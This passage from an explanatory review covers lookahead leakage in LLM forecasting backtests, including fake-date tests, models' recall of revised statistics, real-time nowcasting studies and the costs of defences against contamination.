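The second test moves the cutoff to the original forecast date, 15 May 2005. The model may now use everything people knew by then, so a difference can come from context, such as knowledge of the political debates of the time, as well as from leakage. Using this context is legitimate, but a model that forecasts long after its training ended won't have it, so the backtest will still overstate how well the model would forecast in practice. If a model fails the first test, the second can't separate leakage from context.

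Eliseev and Seleznev ran both tests on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, using 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, three variables, and 100 forecasts per prompt. No model passed either test for any variable, even after a strict correction for multiple testing. The differences were largest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. With figures from May 2021, for example, all three models forecast higher growth when given the real date, because it linked the figures to the recovery from COVID-19.

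These failures are good evidence that the models don't follow cutoffs, but weaker evidence that they used the outcomes. The first test forbids knowledge of the three years before the forecast date, even though a real forecaster would have had that knowledge. Eliseev and Seleznev read samples of the explanations from that test and found many signs of this knowledge, but very few references to anything after the forecast date. In the clearest leak, which came from the second test, Qwen3 cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009 when forecasting inflation as of August 2008.

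The models' forecasts also changed slightly with the date for no good reason. Qwen3's growth forecasts sometimes varied with the month, but large differences between real and fake dates remained when Eliseev and Seleznev matched the months.

### What a model remembers about past statistics

In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past US statistics without giving it a search tool. For the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for quarterly GDP growth.

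The model also mixed different versions of the GDP figures. Crane and colleagues asked for the first published figure, but when they fitted the answers as a weighted average of the first and fully revised figures, the revised figure received 34% of the weight. A model asked to imitate a forecaster in 1995 may therefore start from economic data that nobody had in 1995.

They also tested whether later quarters influenced what the model recalled, despite an instruction to ignore them. Let εₜ be the published growth figure for a quarter minus the recalled one, and let ωₜ₊₁ be the next quarter's growth minus the professional forecasters' prediction of it. The regression is

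εₜ = a + cωₜ₊₁ + controls + u.

If the model ignores the future, c should be zero. If a surprisingly strong next quarter raises the recalled figure, c is negative.

Without controls, c was close to zero. After controlling for recent growth and the professionals' prediction, it was −0.27 for 1960–1989 and −0.16 for 1990–2024 without 2020, both highly significant. In the later period, a surprise of one percentage point raised the recalled figure for the previous quarter by about 0.16 points. But for the full period with 2020 included, c was −0.015 and not significant. Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

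The test also assumes that the professionals' forecasts are efficient, but there is good evidence that their average forecasts underreact. Part of each "surprise" may therefore have been predictable at the time, so a model's forecasts could correlate with it even if the model had not seen the outcome. The controls for recent growth reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

The model also made mistakes about release dates. Crane and colleagues asked it which month's figures were the latest available on each day of a 60-week period. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one of 13 indicators named figures that the agencies had not yet released. It also often named outdated figures. Telling it to be less cautious reduced the outdated answers but made premature ones more common.

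### Forecasts in real time

*Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (Faria e Castro and Leibovici, 2024) found that, in backtests, Google's PaLM had lower squared errors than the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years from 2019 to 2023. PaLM's forecasts also returned to 2% more slowly than the survey's. This was correct during the inflation surge, but we would also expect it from a model that had learned about the surge in training.

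*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a San Francisco Fed study, tested ChatGPT's inflation forecasts both in simulated past conditions and in real time. The forecasts were comparable to existing benchmarks in the simulations, but largely inaccurate and stale in real time. Leakage would produce this gap, but so would the model's lack of context for periods its training data doesn't cover. In either case, the backtest was a poor predictor of live accuracy.

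Models that can search for recent data have done better on an easier task. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used four models with web search to estimate 16 US indicators every hour before their official release. These estimates are called nowcasts because they cover the current or most recent period. The main score compares each model with the consensus of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg and gives more weight to indicators that move share prices.

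GPT-5 tied with the consensus, scoring +0.004 where zero is a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models did somewhat worse. Consumer prices, retail sales and a price index for personal consumption accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. When Zhao and colleagues simulated bets on consumer prices, all four models trailed both the consensus and the Cleveland Fed's nowcast. Leakage can't explain these errors, because the official figures didn't exist yet.

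In a later round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made an apparently correctable mistake and would probably have done better by staying closer to the consensus. Its departures from the consensus averaged 0.97, compared with 0.62 for the actual surprises, and were in the right direction only 38% of the time. A team of agents built on the same model departed by only 0.26 on average and was right about the direction 54% of the time. The team scored +0.020, compared with −0.080 for the single agent.

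### What the defences cost

The easiest defence is to give the model better instructions. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) proposes two prompts. One asks the model to state its cutoff before answering, and the other asks it to list relevant facts with their years. But a prompt can't remove an outcome from the model's parameters, and the fake date tests show how easily a strict instruction can fail.

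Anonymising the data makes outcomes harder for a model to recall. Crane and colleagues cite studies that hid the identity of companies in accounts, earnings calls or headlines, and the tests of extrapolation from stock returns left out names and dates. However, Dehkordi and colleagues found that three commercial models could often identify companies from anonymised news. Anonymising also removes information that a model could legitimately use. A tester can hide the name on a series of returns, but a question about a particular election makes little sense without the country and the candidates.

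Testing only on events after the training cutoff is a stronger check, and Bybee used it on newspaper headlines. It leaves fewer events to test, and the training data may include events after the stated cutoff. When Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a mid-November meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. The answer may have been a guess, since reports of a possible visit had appeared in October. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided that the developer doesn't add later news to the system prompt.

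Comparing a model's accuracy before and after its cutoff can be a misleading way to measure leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the models still did significantly better on the older questions. Models have more information about the world near their cutoffs than about the world a year later.

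They instead test for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, relative to other models' accuracy on the same questions. They found a drop for GPT-5.5, equal to a 0.078 rise in squared error, though with only 60 questions before the cutoff. They found no significant drop for three other leading models, but their test could have missed drops smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

Asking models what they know is less reliable. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about US statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. The models chose among several possible values and, in a separate question, said whether they knew the answer. The researchers estimated when each model's knowledge ended from its accuracy over time, measured on 1,340 facts chosen or scored so that simple guesses, such as repeating last month's value, would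 not help. Choosing at random would be correct about 27% of the time.

| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it denies knowing, before its knowledge ends | Correct when it denies knowing, afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 75% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 37% | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 31% | 27% |

A tester who kept only the facts that GPT-5 labelled as unknown would therefore have a badly contaminated backtest. The labels needn't be dishonest, since a model can put more probability on the right answer without being close to certain. Such partial leakage distorts the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope. Giving GPT-5 a past date cut its claims of knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%.

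Testing a model on dated facts is a better way to find where its knowledge ends. The test takes about 9,000 short prompts per model. Llama's accuracy on these facts fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. The result may not carry over to other subjects, so Llama could still answer questions about a famous event from 2022.

Developers can also train models only on text from before a fixed date. This should prevent leakage if the text is dated correctly, but it is expensive. The models that Qian and colleagues tested had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and scored close to chance even on facts from before their cutoffs, so we could learn little from their forecasts about those of a leading model.

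Live forecasts are the best defence, but they take the longest. Zhao and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of nowcasts in their main evaluation, but 16 indicators over five months give at most about 80 outcomes. In the running example, detecting an error-on-revision slope of 1 takes about 165 independent events. At 16 releases a month, that would take more than ten months even if every release were independent, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model.
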